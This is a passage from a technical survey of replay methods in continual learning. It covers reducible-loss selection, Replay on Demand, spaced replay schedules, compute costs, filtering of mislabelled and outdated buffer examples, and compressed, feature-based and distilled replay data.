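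Selecting examples by reducible loss, which uses a held-out reference, gives strong protection against wrong labels. Mindermann and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Accuracy was 28% when training on the highest-loss images, 85% with random selection and 91% with reducible loss. With clean labels, highest-loss selection reached 90% and random selection 87%, so the wrong labels caused the collapse. On clean CIFAR-100, however, highest-loss selection reached only 42%, compared with 54% for random selection and 61% for reducible loss.

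In *Coreset Selection via Reducible Loss in Continual Learning*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) use reducible loss to choose which examples to store in the buffer, rather than which stored examples to replay. They treat the buffer as a coreset and argue that existing selection methods mostly rely on inefficient probabilistic sampling. Reducible loss suits this problem because an ambiguous image keeps a high loss whichever subset the network trains on, so trying to lower that loss wastes buffer slots.

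### Replay on Demand

Developers often adapt a finished language model by continuing its pretraining on text from a new domain. Old text is plentiful in this setting but computation is limited, so each old passage in a batch takes the place of a new one. Most methods fix the share of old text in advance. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead scores old and new passages on the same scale and uses the scores to choose which go in the batch.

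The method scores examples against two reference models. For new text, the reference is a specialist, a copy of the model trained on the new domain alone until its loss stops improving. The score is the current loss minus the specialist's loss, which estimates how much is left to learn. The specialist has forgotten a great deal, but this doesn't matter because it is used only to score new text. For old text, the reference is the original model before any new training, so the score is the rise in loss since training began.

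Each step draws 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, on average half old and half new, and trains on the 1,024 with the highest scores, whether old or new. Suppose a batch has room for two of four candidates. Early in training, the two new passages might score 0.40 and 0.30 and the two old ones zero, so the model trains only on new text. Later, the new passages might score 0.15 and 0.05 and the old ones 0.10 and 0.01, so the model trains on one of each. In the experiments, replay made up none of the batch at first and 19% to 32% towards the end.

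Thede and colleagues adapted Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model to legal and to German text while replaying the model's own pretraining data. For Alibaba's Qwen models, whose pretraining data are not public, they replayed the Nemotron data instead. The table shows the loss on held-out text from the new domain, the rise in loss on held-out general text, and the average drop in accuracy, in points, across four groups of multiple-choice tests. Lower is better for all three.

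| Model and domain | Method | Share of old text | Loss on new domain | Rise in loss on general text | Drop in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | No replay | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| | Random replay | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| | Random replay | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| | Replay on Demand | 21% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | No replay | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
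| | Random replay | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| | Random replay | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| | Replay on Demand | 24% | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 9B, German | No replay | 0% | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| | Random replay | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| | Random replay | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| | Replay on Demand | 16% | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

On legal text, Thede and colleagues' method reduced the rise in loss by 13% compared with 20% random replay, which replays about as much old text. They emphasise a 43% reduction, but that is against 10% random replay, which replays about half as much. The German result for Nemotron is stronger. With their method, the model forgot about as little as with 32% random replay, while replaying less and learning German better. They ran each condition once, so small differences could be noise. In practice, the method's advantage is that it finds a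 good replay share in one run, whereas a developer using random replay has to try several shares.

The Qwen results are weaker. Test accuracy on German dropped by 6.1 points, compared with 5.2 with a similar amount of random replay, and the pattern was the same for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (10.7 against 9.0). Thede and colleagues attribute this to the substitute data. Qwen had not fully learned Nvidia's text, so training on it could lower the loss by teaching the model that text instead of restoring lost abilities. Most of the gap was in reasoning and mathematics.

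An ablation changed the method's parts one at a time while keeping the average share of old text the same. With a fixed share, choosing old passages by score gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting as choosing them at random. Also scoring the new passages improved learning. Forgetting fell substantially only when old and new passages competed for places, so most of that reduction came from letting the share of old text vary during training, not from finding the most forgotten passages.

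Competition changes both how much old text the model replays at each point in training and which text it replays. The ablation did not include random replay with the same rising share, which would show whether the timing alone is enough. It might be, because Verwimp and colleagues improved accuracy without any scoring by taking extra steps on the buffer after each task. The scores do direct replay as intended. In the German run with Nemotron, the sources that the model forgot most without replay appeared in training at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data.

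The method also implicitly weights forgetting against new learning by counting a unit of excess loss on old text the same as a unit on new text. If each token the model had ever learned counted equally, forgetting would weigh about 4,000 times as much, because Nemotron's pretraining corpus is that much larger than the new one. Both reference models also score text they were trained on. The specialist trains for about two and a half passes on the new text, so memorised passages could look more learnable than they are. With billions of tokens and so few passes, this effect is probably small except for text that appears many times.

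### Spacing replay over time

People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and they remember more if they review material at growing intervals. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang et al., 2026) applies this pattern to language models that learn a sequence of tasks with a buffer holding 2% of each task's data. The method controls only when replay happens and does not account for the difficulty of individual examples.

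The method measures time by how far the weights have moved, summing the length of every update since the task began. One "day" is the distance covered in the first 24 steps, and replay happens on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30. Because updates shrink as a task goes on, later days last more steps. Day 7 fell between about steps 140 and 180, depending on the task. During replay, the method also penalises movement away from the weights saved at the end of the previous task.

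On 15 text-generation tasks with the same amount of replay, growing intervals between replays gave a final score of 42.5, against 40.9 for even intervals and 37.2 for shrinking ones. Measuring the growing intervals in training steps instead of weight movement gave 41.3. These figures all come from a single task order and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Removing the penalty on weight movement lowered the score by 2.6 points, more than the 1.6 points lost by spacing replay evenly.

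FOREVER replays most often at the start of a task, whereas Replay on Demand replays nothing at first and most towards the end. The difference may come from the length of training, though neither group tested the other's schedule. FOREVER's tasks have 1,000 training examples each, and the largest weight changes come early. Replay on Demand trains on about 12 billion tokens, and its scores for old text stay near zero until the loss on that text has risen. It also measures forgetting only at the end of training, so a temporary drop in performance at the start would not affect its results.

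*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) schedules each example separately using SuperMemo-2, a rule designed for people reviewing flashcards. Each time the model trains on a passage, the passage gets a grade from 0 to 5, higher when perplexity is lower. A grade below 3 makes the passage due again at the next step. Otherwise the interval is 1 step, then 6, and is then multiplied each time by a factor that starts at 2.5 and rises or falls with the grades. A passage that always gets a 4 keeps the factor at 2.5 and comes back at intervals of 1, 6, 15 and 38 steps. Up to 20% of each batch is old text, drawn at random from the passages that are due.

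They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on recent changes to Wikipedia. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about old and new content was:

| Training | Old content | New content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 13.1% | 33.7% |
| No replay | 11.7% | 17.0% | 14.4% |
| Uniform draw | 25.2% | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| Highest perplexity first | 27.4% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
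| Spaced reviews | 49.0% | about 20% | 34.6% |

Always drawing the hardest passages protected old knowledge only slightly better than drawing uniformly. The model learned much more new content this way, but the rule also selected the hardest new passages, so the gain doesn't come from replay alone. Spaced reviews preserved far more old knowledge. Their average accuracy is within the margin of error of both the hardest-first rule and the model before any update, so the case for them depends on how much one values old knowledge over new. Several accuracies are below the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions, which suggests the test partly measures whether the model answers in the expected format.

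In a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, uniform replay did more damage than no replay. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 77.6% before the update. After it, accuracy was 38.8% without replay, 6.8% with uniform replay and 76.7% with spaced reviews. Atreya and colleagues warn that uniform replay can harm reasoning in this way, but they trained each model once and don't know the cause. In the experiments by Thede and colleagues, random replay roughly halved the loss of test accuracy, so the collapse under uniform replay is probably specific to this setup.

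The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Atreya and colleagues raised the share of old text from 20% to 35%, accuracy on old content fell from 49.6% to 23.4%. The grade depends on raw perplexity, so a garbled passage that the model can never predict fails every review and is always due for replay. Reducible loss would give such a passage a low score.

### What the scoring costs

Scoring examples uses computation that could go to more training. Ameya Prabhu, who had proposed GDumb, argued with colleagues in 2023 that many real systems are limited by computation rather than storage. They found that uniform sampling was competitive with more elaborate methods when all had the same limited computation.

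A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that computing an example's loss takes at most a third of the work of training on it. At a third, and leaving out the cost of training reference models, the rules compare as follows:

| Drawing rule | Scoring work per step | Cost per step, uniform draw = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximally interfered retrieval | Trial step on 10 examples, then 50 candidates scored twice | about 3.2 |
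| Reducible loss, top tenth | 10 candidates scored for each one used | about 4.3 |
| Replay on Demand | 2 candidates scored for each one used | about 1.7 |
| Spaced reviews | Grade taken from the training loss | 1.04 (measured) |

In tests by Aljundi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, taking five steps per batch with random replay raised accuracy only from 41.3% to 42.4%. Maximally interfered retrieval, which replays the most disturbed examples, reached 47.6% with a single step and less computation. Improvements that need less computation should probably come first, though. Augmentation needs very little, and in tests by Caccia and colleagues it gave random replay a larger gain with the same number of stored images.

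Selecting examples by reducible loss saves computation when the data are poor. On a million clothing photos collected from the web, many with wrong labels, it matched the best accuracy of random selection with 2.7 times less computation, including the reference model. On clean CIFAR-10 it halved the number of passes needed to reach 80% accuracy (39 against 79), but each step took more than four times as much computation, so the total roughly doubled. Mindermann and colleagues point out that separate machines can do the scoring in parallel, so training may still finish sooner.

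Thede and colleagues gave Replay on Demand and random replay the same number of training tokens, but that count excludes the scoring and the run that produces the specialist. With both included, Replay on Demand takes up to 2.7 times as much computation as one ordinary run. They also trained Nemotron on all the available old and new text for about twice the usual number of tokens. On German, that run ended with less forgetting than Replay on Demand (a rise in loss of 0.051 against 0.073) but learned the new text slightly less well (a loss of 1.808 against 1.788). At equal computation, neither method is clearly better.

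A small model can do most of the scoring for a large one. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches that the method chose for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same batches in the same order. The larger model's loss on general text rose by 0.024, compared with 0.027 with 32% random replay and 0.483 without replay. Its test accuracy fell by 5.0 points, compared with 4.4 with random replay.

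## Mislabelled, outlying and outdated examples in the buffer

Selecting hard examples for replay assumes that a high loss means the model still has something to learn, whereas people who clean datasets take it as a sign that the label is wrong. Networks tend to fit correct labels early in training and wrong ones later, so for a while most mislabelled examples have a higher loss than most correct ones. The small-loss rule, a popular noise filter, therefore keeps only the examples with the lowest loss, and would fill a buffer with nearly the opposite examples from a rule that favours hard ones. Methods built for unreliable labels often begin by discarding high-loss examples, but in *Axle Sensor Fusion for Online Continual Wheel Fault Detection* (2026), one version of a system that looks for damaged railway wheels keeps past examples whose loss exceeds a threshold.

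### How a few wrong labels fill a buffer

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the size of the effect. A stream of 10,000 examples has 9,000 ordinary ones, 500 that are rare but correct, and 500 with wrong labels. The storage rule keeps every example whose loss exceeds a threshold, which selects 1% of the ordinary examples, 30% of the rare ones and 80% of the mislabelled ones, or 640 in total. The table compares this buffer with 640 random examples and with the 640 lowest-loss examples, which are assumed to include ten rare examples and no wrong labels.

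| Storage rule | Ordinary | Rare but correct | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 576 | 32 | 32 |
| Highest loss | 90 | 150 | 400 |
| Lowest loss | 630 | 10 | 0 |

Wrong labels make up 5% of the stream but 62.5% of the high-loss buffer. In general, let ε be the share of wrong labels in the stream, a the fraction of them above the threshold, and b the fraction of correct examples above it. The share of wrong labels in the buffer is then

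ε a / (ε a + (1 − ε) b)

Here the buffer stores 80% of the mislabelled examples and about 2.5% of the correctly labelled ones. At these rates, a stream with 1% wrong labels produces a buffer with 24% wrong labels, and a stream with 20% produces a buffer with 89%. The low-loss buffer avoids mislabelled examples, but it holds a third as many rare examples as a random buffer.

### Self-Purified Replay

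Wrong labels damage replay even when the storage rule ignores the loss. In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) gave random wrong labels to 20%, 40% or 60% of a set of handwritten digits. A network then learned the digits two classes at a time, with a reservoir buffer of 300 images. Its final accuracy was 58.6%, 41.8% and 27.2%, respectively. A network trained on all the data together, with the same wrong labels, reached 94.5%, 90.5% and 79.8%. Going from 20% to 60% wrong labels lowered accuracy by 15 points in joint training and 31 points with replay. Joint training has thousands of correct images to offset the errors, whereas the buffer holds only about 30 images per digit. The replay network's accuracy on the first pair of digits also fell faster when more labels were wrong.

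The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose trains most of the network without labels:

1. New examples go into a temporary buffer.
2. When it is full, an auxiliary network trains on its images alone. It learns to give two altered copies of one image similar features and different images different features.
3. For each label, the program links the images by the similarity of these features. An image scores high if it resembles many images that themselves score high.
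4. The program splits the scores into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as clean. Images that probably belong to it move to a second, purified buffer.
5. The main network trains on the images in both buffers, also without labels.
6. To classify, a copy of the main network gets an output layer and trains on the purified buffer with its labels.

The filter depends on the correct images forming the largest cluster under each label. This condition is easy to meet when the errors are random. With 60% wrong labels, about 40% of the images labeled 1 are still real 1s, while each of the other nine digits makes up less than 7%.

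On the digits, the full method reached 85.4%, 86.7% and 84.8% accuracy at the three noise levels, and its filter removed at least 93% of the wrong labels. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10 photographs. When 60% of the labels were wrong, the filter removed only 54% of the wrong ones, so more than a quarter of the purified buffer was still mislabelled. Accuracy was 40.0%, against 16.8% with ordinary replay.

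The filter hurt performance on WebVision, a set of web images with natural labelling errors, where label-free training reached 48.0% with an unfiltered reservoir buffer and 40.0% with the purified one. Kim and colleagues suggest that abstract classes such as "Spiral" and "Cinema" have no single main cluster for the filter to keep. This was their only test on natural errors, so the gains on random errors may be weak evidence that filtering helps on a real stream.

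### Letting the network forget its errors

The small-loss rule works less well in continual learning than in ordinary training. A network that has already learned several tasks adapts quickly to the next one, so it fits correct and wrong labels at almost the same time. Once it has memorised its buffer, the mislabelled examples stored there have a low loss too.

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of a dataset until it classified every example correctly, then trained it on the other half. For each example in the first half, they recorded the epoch after which the network never classified it correctly again. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and did not forget examples that were merely complex. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, this forgetting time identified the errors with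 a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Measures taken while the network learned the first half scored between 0.58 and 0.90.

*May the Forgetting Be with You* (Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training schedule called Alternate Experience Replay. In "learning" epochs, the network replays the buffer as usual, and the buffer does not change. In "forgetting" epochs, the network trains on new data alone. The loss on mislabelled images in the buffer then rises steeply while the loss on correctly labelled ones stays low, and the method uses this gap to update the buffer. At the end of each forgetting epoch, it restores the weights saved at the start, so the forgetting does no lasting damage. However, this means half the training epochs do not improve the model.

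When choosing what to store, the method applies the small-loss rule to new data and the hard-example rule to old data. Only the 25% of examples with the lowest loss in each new batch can enter the buffer. When the method evicts an example from the current task, it tends to remove one with a high loss, which is probably mislabelled. When it evicts one from an earlier task, it tends to remove one with a low loss and so keeps the hard ones. Keeping hard examples makes sense only if the filter worked when they arrived, and Millunzi and colleagues accept that a few mislabelled examples will survive.

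They trained on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 50 passes over each:

| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 25.1% | 14.6% | 8.9% |
| PuriDivER, adapted to many passes | 41.3% | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Alternate replay | 44.3% | 38.6% | 26.3% |
| Alternate replay, with extra buffer training | 46.1% | 40.3% | 34.8% |
| All data together, errors included | 54.8% | 38.5% | 23.4% |

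PuriDivER, an earlier method, balances the purity of the buffer against its diversity. It also trains further on the buffer after each task, using doubtful examples without their labels. The fairest comparison is therefore with the fourth row, where alternate replay leads by three to eight points.

In the ablation at 60% noise, the simplest part, a loss filter, helped most. Replay with the asymmetric loss of Caccia and colleagues reached 11.7%. Keeping the 75% of each batch with the highest loss out of the buffer raised this to 20.0%, alternating the epochs raised it to 24.2%, and the eviction rule, which keeps hard old examples, raised it to 26.3%. That last gain of about two points came only after the filter had removed most of the errors.

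### Filters since 2025

More recent methods use evidence beyond the loss at a single moment. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) checks each example twice, once on arrival and again with a newer version of the filtering model. An example enters the clean or the noisy replay buffer only if the two results agree. *ErrorEraser* (2025) presents an add-on that uses the data distribution to estimate which labels are probably wrong, then tries to erase what the model has learned from them.

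Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, address a weakness of maximally interfered retrieval. If an example has a wrong label, a rise in its loss may mean that the model is improving. Their method, SPHERE, therefore averages each rise with the rises of similar examples:

smoothed rise = (δ + n · a) / (1 + n)

Here δ is the example's own rise, a is the average rise among its neighbours, and n is the neighbours' total weight, which grows with their number and closeness. Suppose n is 4. A mislabelled image with a rise of 0.90 whose neighbours average −0.05 gets a smoothed rise of 0.14. A correctly labelled image with a rise of 0.40 whose neighbours average 0.35 gets 0.36, so it takes priority. SPHERE then turns the smoothed values into replay weights and mixes them with uniform replay.

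The gains are small next to those from cleaning the buffer. With one pass over CIFAR-100, 2,000 buffer slots and 40% of labels wrong, uniform replay and a version of maximally interfered retrieval both reached 10.2% accuracy, and uniform replay with SPHERE reached 12.2%. PuriDivER reached 37.2%, or 39.1% with SPHERE added. PuriDivER also trains separately on the buffer, but GDumb, which does this without a filter, reached only 12.5%.

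Sun and colleagues tested mostly random errors, which suit their method. If every image of a certain kind has the same wrong label, the neighbours' losses will rise together and the smoothing will not help. They also applied SPHERE to a language model learning to write programs, which was rewarded for passing one visible test that some incorrect programs also pass. Accuracy on the full tests was 49.1%, against 42.8% with uniform replay. But a control with scrambled neighbour relations reached 48.6%, so little of that gain can come from the neighbours.

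### What outlier removal costs

Hurtado's method discards an image if too few of its nearest neighbours share its label, then stores a random selection of the rest. This removes mislabelled images, but also correctly labelled ones that resemble another class.

The tests used standard image sets without added label errors. They compared several rules with five stored images per class and ten passes over each task:

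| Storage rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal classes | 23.1% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| Highest loss | 18.8% | 11.1% | 15.2% |
| Lowest loss | 20.7% | 17.7% | 22.1% |
| Outliers removed, then random | 24.7% | 19.1% | 26.3% |
| Highest share of same-label neighbours | 25.3% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Lowest share of same-label neighbours | 20.0% | 13.0% | 23.4% |

Storing the highest-loss images gave the worst result in every column, even though nobody had corrupted the labels. Storing the lowest-loss images beat random storage only on CIFAR-100. On CORe50, which consists of video frames of objects, always taking the images with the most uniform neighbourhoods did worse than random storage because the chosen images were nearly identical and covered too little of each class. Dropping clear outliers and then drawing at random avoids this, but its lead also shrinks as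 memory grows. On CIFAR-100 with 20 images per class, herding overtook it, 26.8% to 25.6%.

Average accuracy changes little when a network forgets rare cases. If a type makes up 1% of a class and the network misclassifies every example of it, accuracy on that class falls by at most one percentage point. Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes, and among the images it forgot first were horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. The labels were right, but the network had been relying on the background. A filter that discards quickly forgotten images would remove these examples, in which the background is misleading. A filter based on neighbours' labels probably would too, since a horse against the sky is likely to have airplanes as its neighbours.

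If one knows which labels are correct, one can measure how often a filter wrongly removes difficult examples. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) proposes to mark the hardest 10%, 20% or 30% of each class as difficult and to count how many of the correct examples that a filter removes are in that group. If the hardest 10% of a class accounted for 40% of the wrongful removals, difficult examples would make up four times as large a share of those removals as of the class. No such count is reported for any of the replay filters above.

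### Examples that used to be right

An outdated example had the right label when it entered the buffer. Sometimes the label becomes wrong because the answer changes, as when a country elects a new president. If the new name appears in the new data as often as the buffer replays the old one, the loss is lowest when the model gives each name a probability of one half. Replaying the old name more often makes the model more confident in it.

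Labels can also be provisional. *SEED* (2026) studies malware detection, where the labels of new programs become more reliable over time. Storing new programs immediately significantly degraded the detector, because replay repeats each labelling error. *SEED* proposes waiting one, three or eleven months before adding an example to the buffer. But malware changes quickly, so a longer wait makes the labels more reliable and the examples more outdated.

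In other cases the label stays the same while what it describes changes. Researchers call any such shift in already learned data "concept drift". Reservoir sampling replaces the outdated examples slowly. If a class returns with as many new images as it had old ones, about half of its buffer slots will still hold old images.

Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, replace outdated images in the buffer. Whenever a known class returns, their method runs its stored images and the new ones through a fixed network and computes the entropy of each prediction. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of entropies. For example, if 30% of the stored images but 70% of the new ones have an entropy below some value, the gap is at least 0.4. If the gap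 is statistically significant, the method deletes every stored image of the class and refills the slots with new ones.

The experiment created drift by bringing old classes back partway through training with heavily distorted images. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one such event. "Full relearning" means retraining on all 5,000 new images of each returning class, whereas realignment needed 125 labeled images per class for the small buffer and 1,250 for the large one.

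| Buffer and loss | No drift | Drift, no response | Realignment | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, ordinary | 34.4% | 32.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
| 500, asymmetric | 57.3% | 37.7% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| 5,000, ordinary | 66.2% | 47.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| 5,000, asymmetric | 68.8% | 44.6% | 73.6% | 71.1% |

Realignment came close to full relearning and beat the runs without drift, perhaps because those runs never received fresh images of old classes. Ashrafee and colleagues also conclude that a larger buffer makes drift worse, since it keeps old images longer. With the ordinary loss, drift lowered the score by 2 points with 500 slots and by 19 with 5,000. But the network with the small buffer already scored low without drift, so its score had little room to fall. With the asymmetric loss, which protects old classes better, the drops were 20 and 24 points, so buffer size probably matters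 less than it appears to with the ordinary loss.

Replacing stored examples can also hurt performance when the buffer has few slots. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and 500 slots, one replay method scored 7.3% after two drifts with realignment, compared with 10.7% when it did not respond to the drifts.

Natural drift was milder and harder to detect. Ashrafee and colleagues first used photographs from about 2004, then reintroduced the same classes with photographs from about 2012 to 2014. The entropy test detected only about half of the shifts, so they replaced it with a test that compares image features. The drift lowered the accuracy of ordinary replay only from 45.0% to 44.3%. Realignment still raised accuracy to 51.5%, but with the asymmetric loss, full relearning reached 59.3% and realignment only 53.0%.

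Neither test uses labels, so if the correct label for the same images changed, the method would not detect the change. The small-loss rule would then make matters worse, because the old examples, which the network has learned well, would have a low loss and pass as clean, while the new and correct ones would appear mislabelled.

### Four kinds of example behind one number

A 0 mislabeled as a 1 and an oddly written 4 can have the same loss, so a rule based only on the current loss will treat them the same.

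| Kind of example | Current loss | Evidence that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | High, then near zero once memorised | Similar inputs have another label; the network forgets it fast |
| Rare but correct | High, then near zero once memorised | The network forgets it slowly; its loss falls when more examples of its type arrive |
| Ambiguous | High until memorised | Careful annotators disagree about it |
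| Outdated | Low, because the network learned it when it was right | Recent examples of the class look different or have another label |

Reducible loss gives both wrong and ambiguous examples a low score, which is enough for deciding what to replay but not for deciding which labels to correct. Entropy has a similar limit. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two images of harmless moles, one mislabelled as melanoma and the other labelled correctly but hard to learn, and entropy alone could not reliably separate such cases. The history of predictions was more useful, because predictions for mislabelled images disagreed with the labels throughout training, while predictions for hard but correctly labelled images agreed only some of the time.

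Other work on ordinary training also favours histories over single values. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025), the loss picked out clean examples well only early in training, and a count of each example's wrong predictions worked better throughout. *Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by comparing how its loss changes over recent epochs with the average change on a small set of trusted examples. The score was used to choose which 30% of the data to skip while training on CIFAR-100 with natural labelling errors. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.4% with one existing method for skipping data, but only from 55.6% to 56.3% with another.

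Filters based on training history need many passes over the data, so they have little information to use when training makes a single pass. When Kim and colleagues tried an existing filter of this kind in that setting, it removed between 7% and 16% of the random wrong labels on handwritten digits.

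## Compressing, distilling and generating replay data

Storage rules usually set a buffer's size in examples, but hardware limits it in bytes. The same space can hold a few exact images or many lower-quality ones. Developers can also store a network's internal features, synthetic images or the old model's outputs instead of the original data, and a language model can generate its own replay text. A smaller record may leave out the detail that made an example hard, but it leaves room for more examples, including rare ones.

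### Many blurred images or a few exact ones

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Replay with Data Compression for Continual Learning*, tested this trade-off with JPEG, which shrinks image files mainly by discarding fine detail. Their networks learned 100 ImageNet classes, the first 50 together and the rest in 5, 10 or 25 steps, with buffer space for 20 original images per class. They tried JPEG quality settings of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90. The same space held 37 images per class at quality 90, 85 at quality 50 and 200 at quality 10. An intermediate setting worked best for both of the existing replay methods, 50 for LUCIR and 75 for PODNet, however many steps there were.

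At quality 50, an image takes 20/85 of its original space, or about 24%. The buffer for all 100 classes can therefore hold 2,000 originals or 8,500 compressed images. The table shows LUCIR's accuracy on all the classes learned so far, averaged over tests after each step:

| Stored images per class | Space used | Accuracy, 5 steps | Accuracy, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 originals | 100% | 72.1% | 63.3% |
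| 40 at quality 50 | 47% | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| 55 at quality 50 | 65% | 72.8% | 66.9% |
| 85 at quality 50 | 100% | 73.6% | 70.4% |

Filling the space with compressed images added 1.6 points with 5 steps and 7.1 points with 25. Even 40 compressed images did better than 20 originals, in less than half the space.

Finding the best quality by trial means training on the whole sequence once per setting, and a model that learns continually does not have the later data yet. Wang and colleagues instead compare the features of the selected images before and after compression. They scale each image's feature vector to length one and compute the volume of the shape that the vectors span. Then

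R = (volume with compressed images) / (volume with the same images uncompressed)

and the rule takes the lowest quality at which R is within 0.5 of 1. For two images, the volume is the area of a parallelogram, which equals the sine of the angle between the vectors. Vectors 30° apart give an area of 0.50. If compression moves them to 40°, the area is 0.64 and R is 1.29, which the rule accepts. At 70° the area is 0.94 and R is 1.88, which it rejects. In the experiments R grew as quality fell, because badly distorted images had features unlike those of the originals. The rule chose 50 for LUCIR and 75 for PODNet, the same as the search, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

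Storing more images makes it more likely that the buffer includes a rare type. Suppose a class has 1,300 images, 13 of them of a rare type, and the buffer stores images at random. The chance of storing at least one of the 13 is about 18% with 20 originals, 59% with 85 images at quality 50, and 89% with 200 at quality 10. The experiments used herding instead, which probably leaves out rare types until the buffer holds more images.

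Wang and colleagues also built one sequence from groups of similar classes and another from dissimilar ones. The best compression quality was 75 for the similar classes and 50 for the dissimilar ones, presumably because telling similar classes apart takes finer detail. The experiment compared classes rather than single images, so it is only indirect evidence that compression does the most harm to an image whose class shows only in a small marking. If compression removes the marking, the image no longer shows its class, and replaying it may do as much harm as replaying a wrongly labelled one.

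Storing hard images at higher quality might avoid this, but nobody tested it here. The closest experiment varied the quality between steps, which did far worse than a fixed quality of 50, 75 or 90 because some classes ended up with many more stored images than others.

### Storing features instead of images

A network's inner layers turn an image into features, and a buffer can hold those instead. Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019), in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, do this with ResNet-18:

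1. Train the whole network on the first 100 ImageNet classes, then freeze all but its last three layers.
2. Pass each new image through the frozen layers, which gives a 7-by-7 grid with 512 numbers in each cell.
3. Cut each cell's numbers into 32 groups of 16. Replace each group with the index of the most similar of 256 standard groups, which takes one byte.
4. For each new image, rebuild approximate features for 50 stored ones and train the last three layers on all of them.

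A compressed example takes 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 bytes, while the raw image takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 bytes, or 96 times as much. The 1.51 GB needed for 10,000 raw images can hold 959,665 compressed examples, about three quarters of the ImageNet training set.

The early layers have to stay frozen because a stored feature is an output they computed at the time of storage. Suppose a 4 once produced the features (1, 0), and further training changes the layers so that it now produces (0, 1). Rehearsing (1, 0) then trains the upper layers on features that 4s no longer produce. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method that generated features for replay but kept updating the early layers, which then forgot what they had learned.

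Hayes and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by freezing layers. Their score divides the network's accuracy by that of a network trained on all the data in the ordinary way, so a score of 1 means the two are equally accurate. Ordinary training with the same layers frozen scored 0.929. REMIND, which sees each example once, scored 0.868 with exact features and 0.855 with compressed ones. Freezing therefore lowered the score by about 0.07 and compression by only about 0.01. Freezing fewer layers would lose less accuracy, but REMIND's compression does not scale well to earlier layers, according to *ACAE-REMIND for Online Continual Learning with Compressed Feature Replay* (2021), which modifies the method so that more of the network can keep training.

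Stored features can take more space than the images they come from. *FETCH* adds a frozen, pretrained encoder to GDumb's procedure of training only on the buffer. A CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, but its 1,024 features take 4,096 bytes because each is a four-byte number. Rounding each feature to one of 8 to 16 levels saved over 85% of that space and gave accuracy close to that of exact features. At 16 levels, an example takes 512 bytes, a sixth of the image's size. On CIFAR-100, the frozen encoder gave higher accuracy than raw images at every buffer size, but on CIFAR-10, raw images did better once there was plenty of storage, probably because the whole network could then learn from them.

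When examples take up this little space, selecting them matters much less. Storing the entire training set raised REMIND's score only from 0.855 to 0.856. Hayes and colleagues also tried choosing which examples to replay by their distance from the current example, number of past replays, or time since last replay. None of these methods beat uniform sampling, but none measured difficulty by loss.

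These scores are averages, so the effect on individual hard examples is again an inference. If the frozen layers give two bird species the same features, replay can't teach the upper layers to separate them. The 256 standard groups also come from the first 100 classes, so an unusual pattern in a later class gets rounded to a more familiar one.

### One synthetic image per class

Dataset distillation creates new examples instead of choosing among real ones. Like a bilevel coreset method, it looks for a small set that trains a good network, but it adjusts the pixels themselves. Rosasco, Carta and colleagues (2021), in *Distilled Replay*, start from one real image per class and solve

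choose x̃ to minimise Σ_s L_real(θ_s), where θ_s = the weights after s training steps on x̃

Here x̃ is the set of synthetic images and L_real is the loss on the real data. They average over many random starting weights, so that the images do not suit only one network. The final accuracies, with one stored image per class and a single pass over the data, were:

| Benchmark | Random real image | Most disturbed real image | Synthetic image | All data kept |
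|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 88% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| Split MNIST | 61% | 59% | 82% | 91% |
| Split Fashion-MNIST | 48% | 45% | 63% | 78% |
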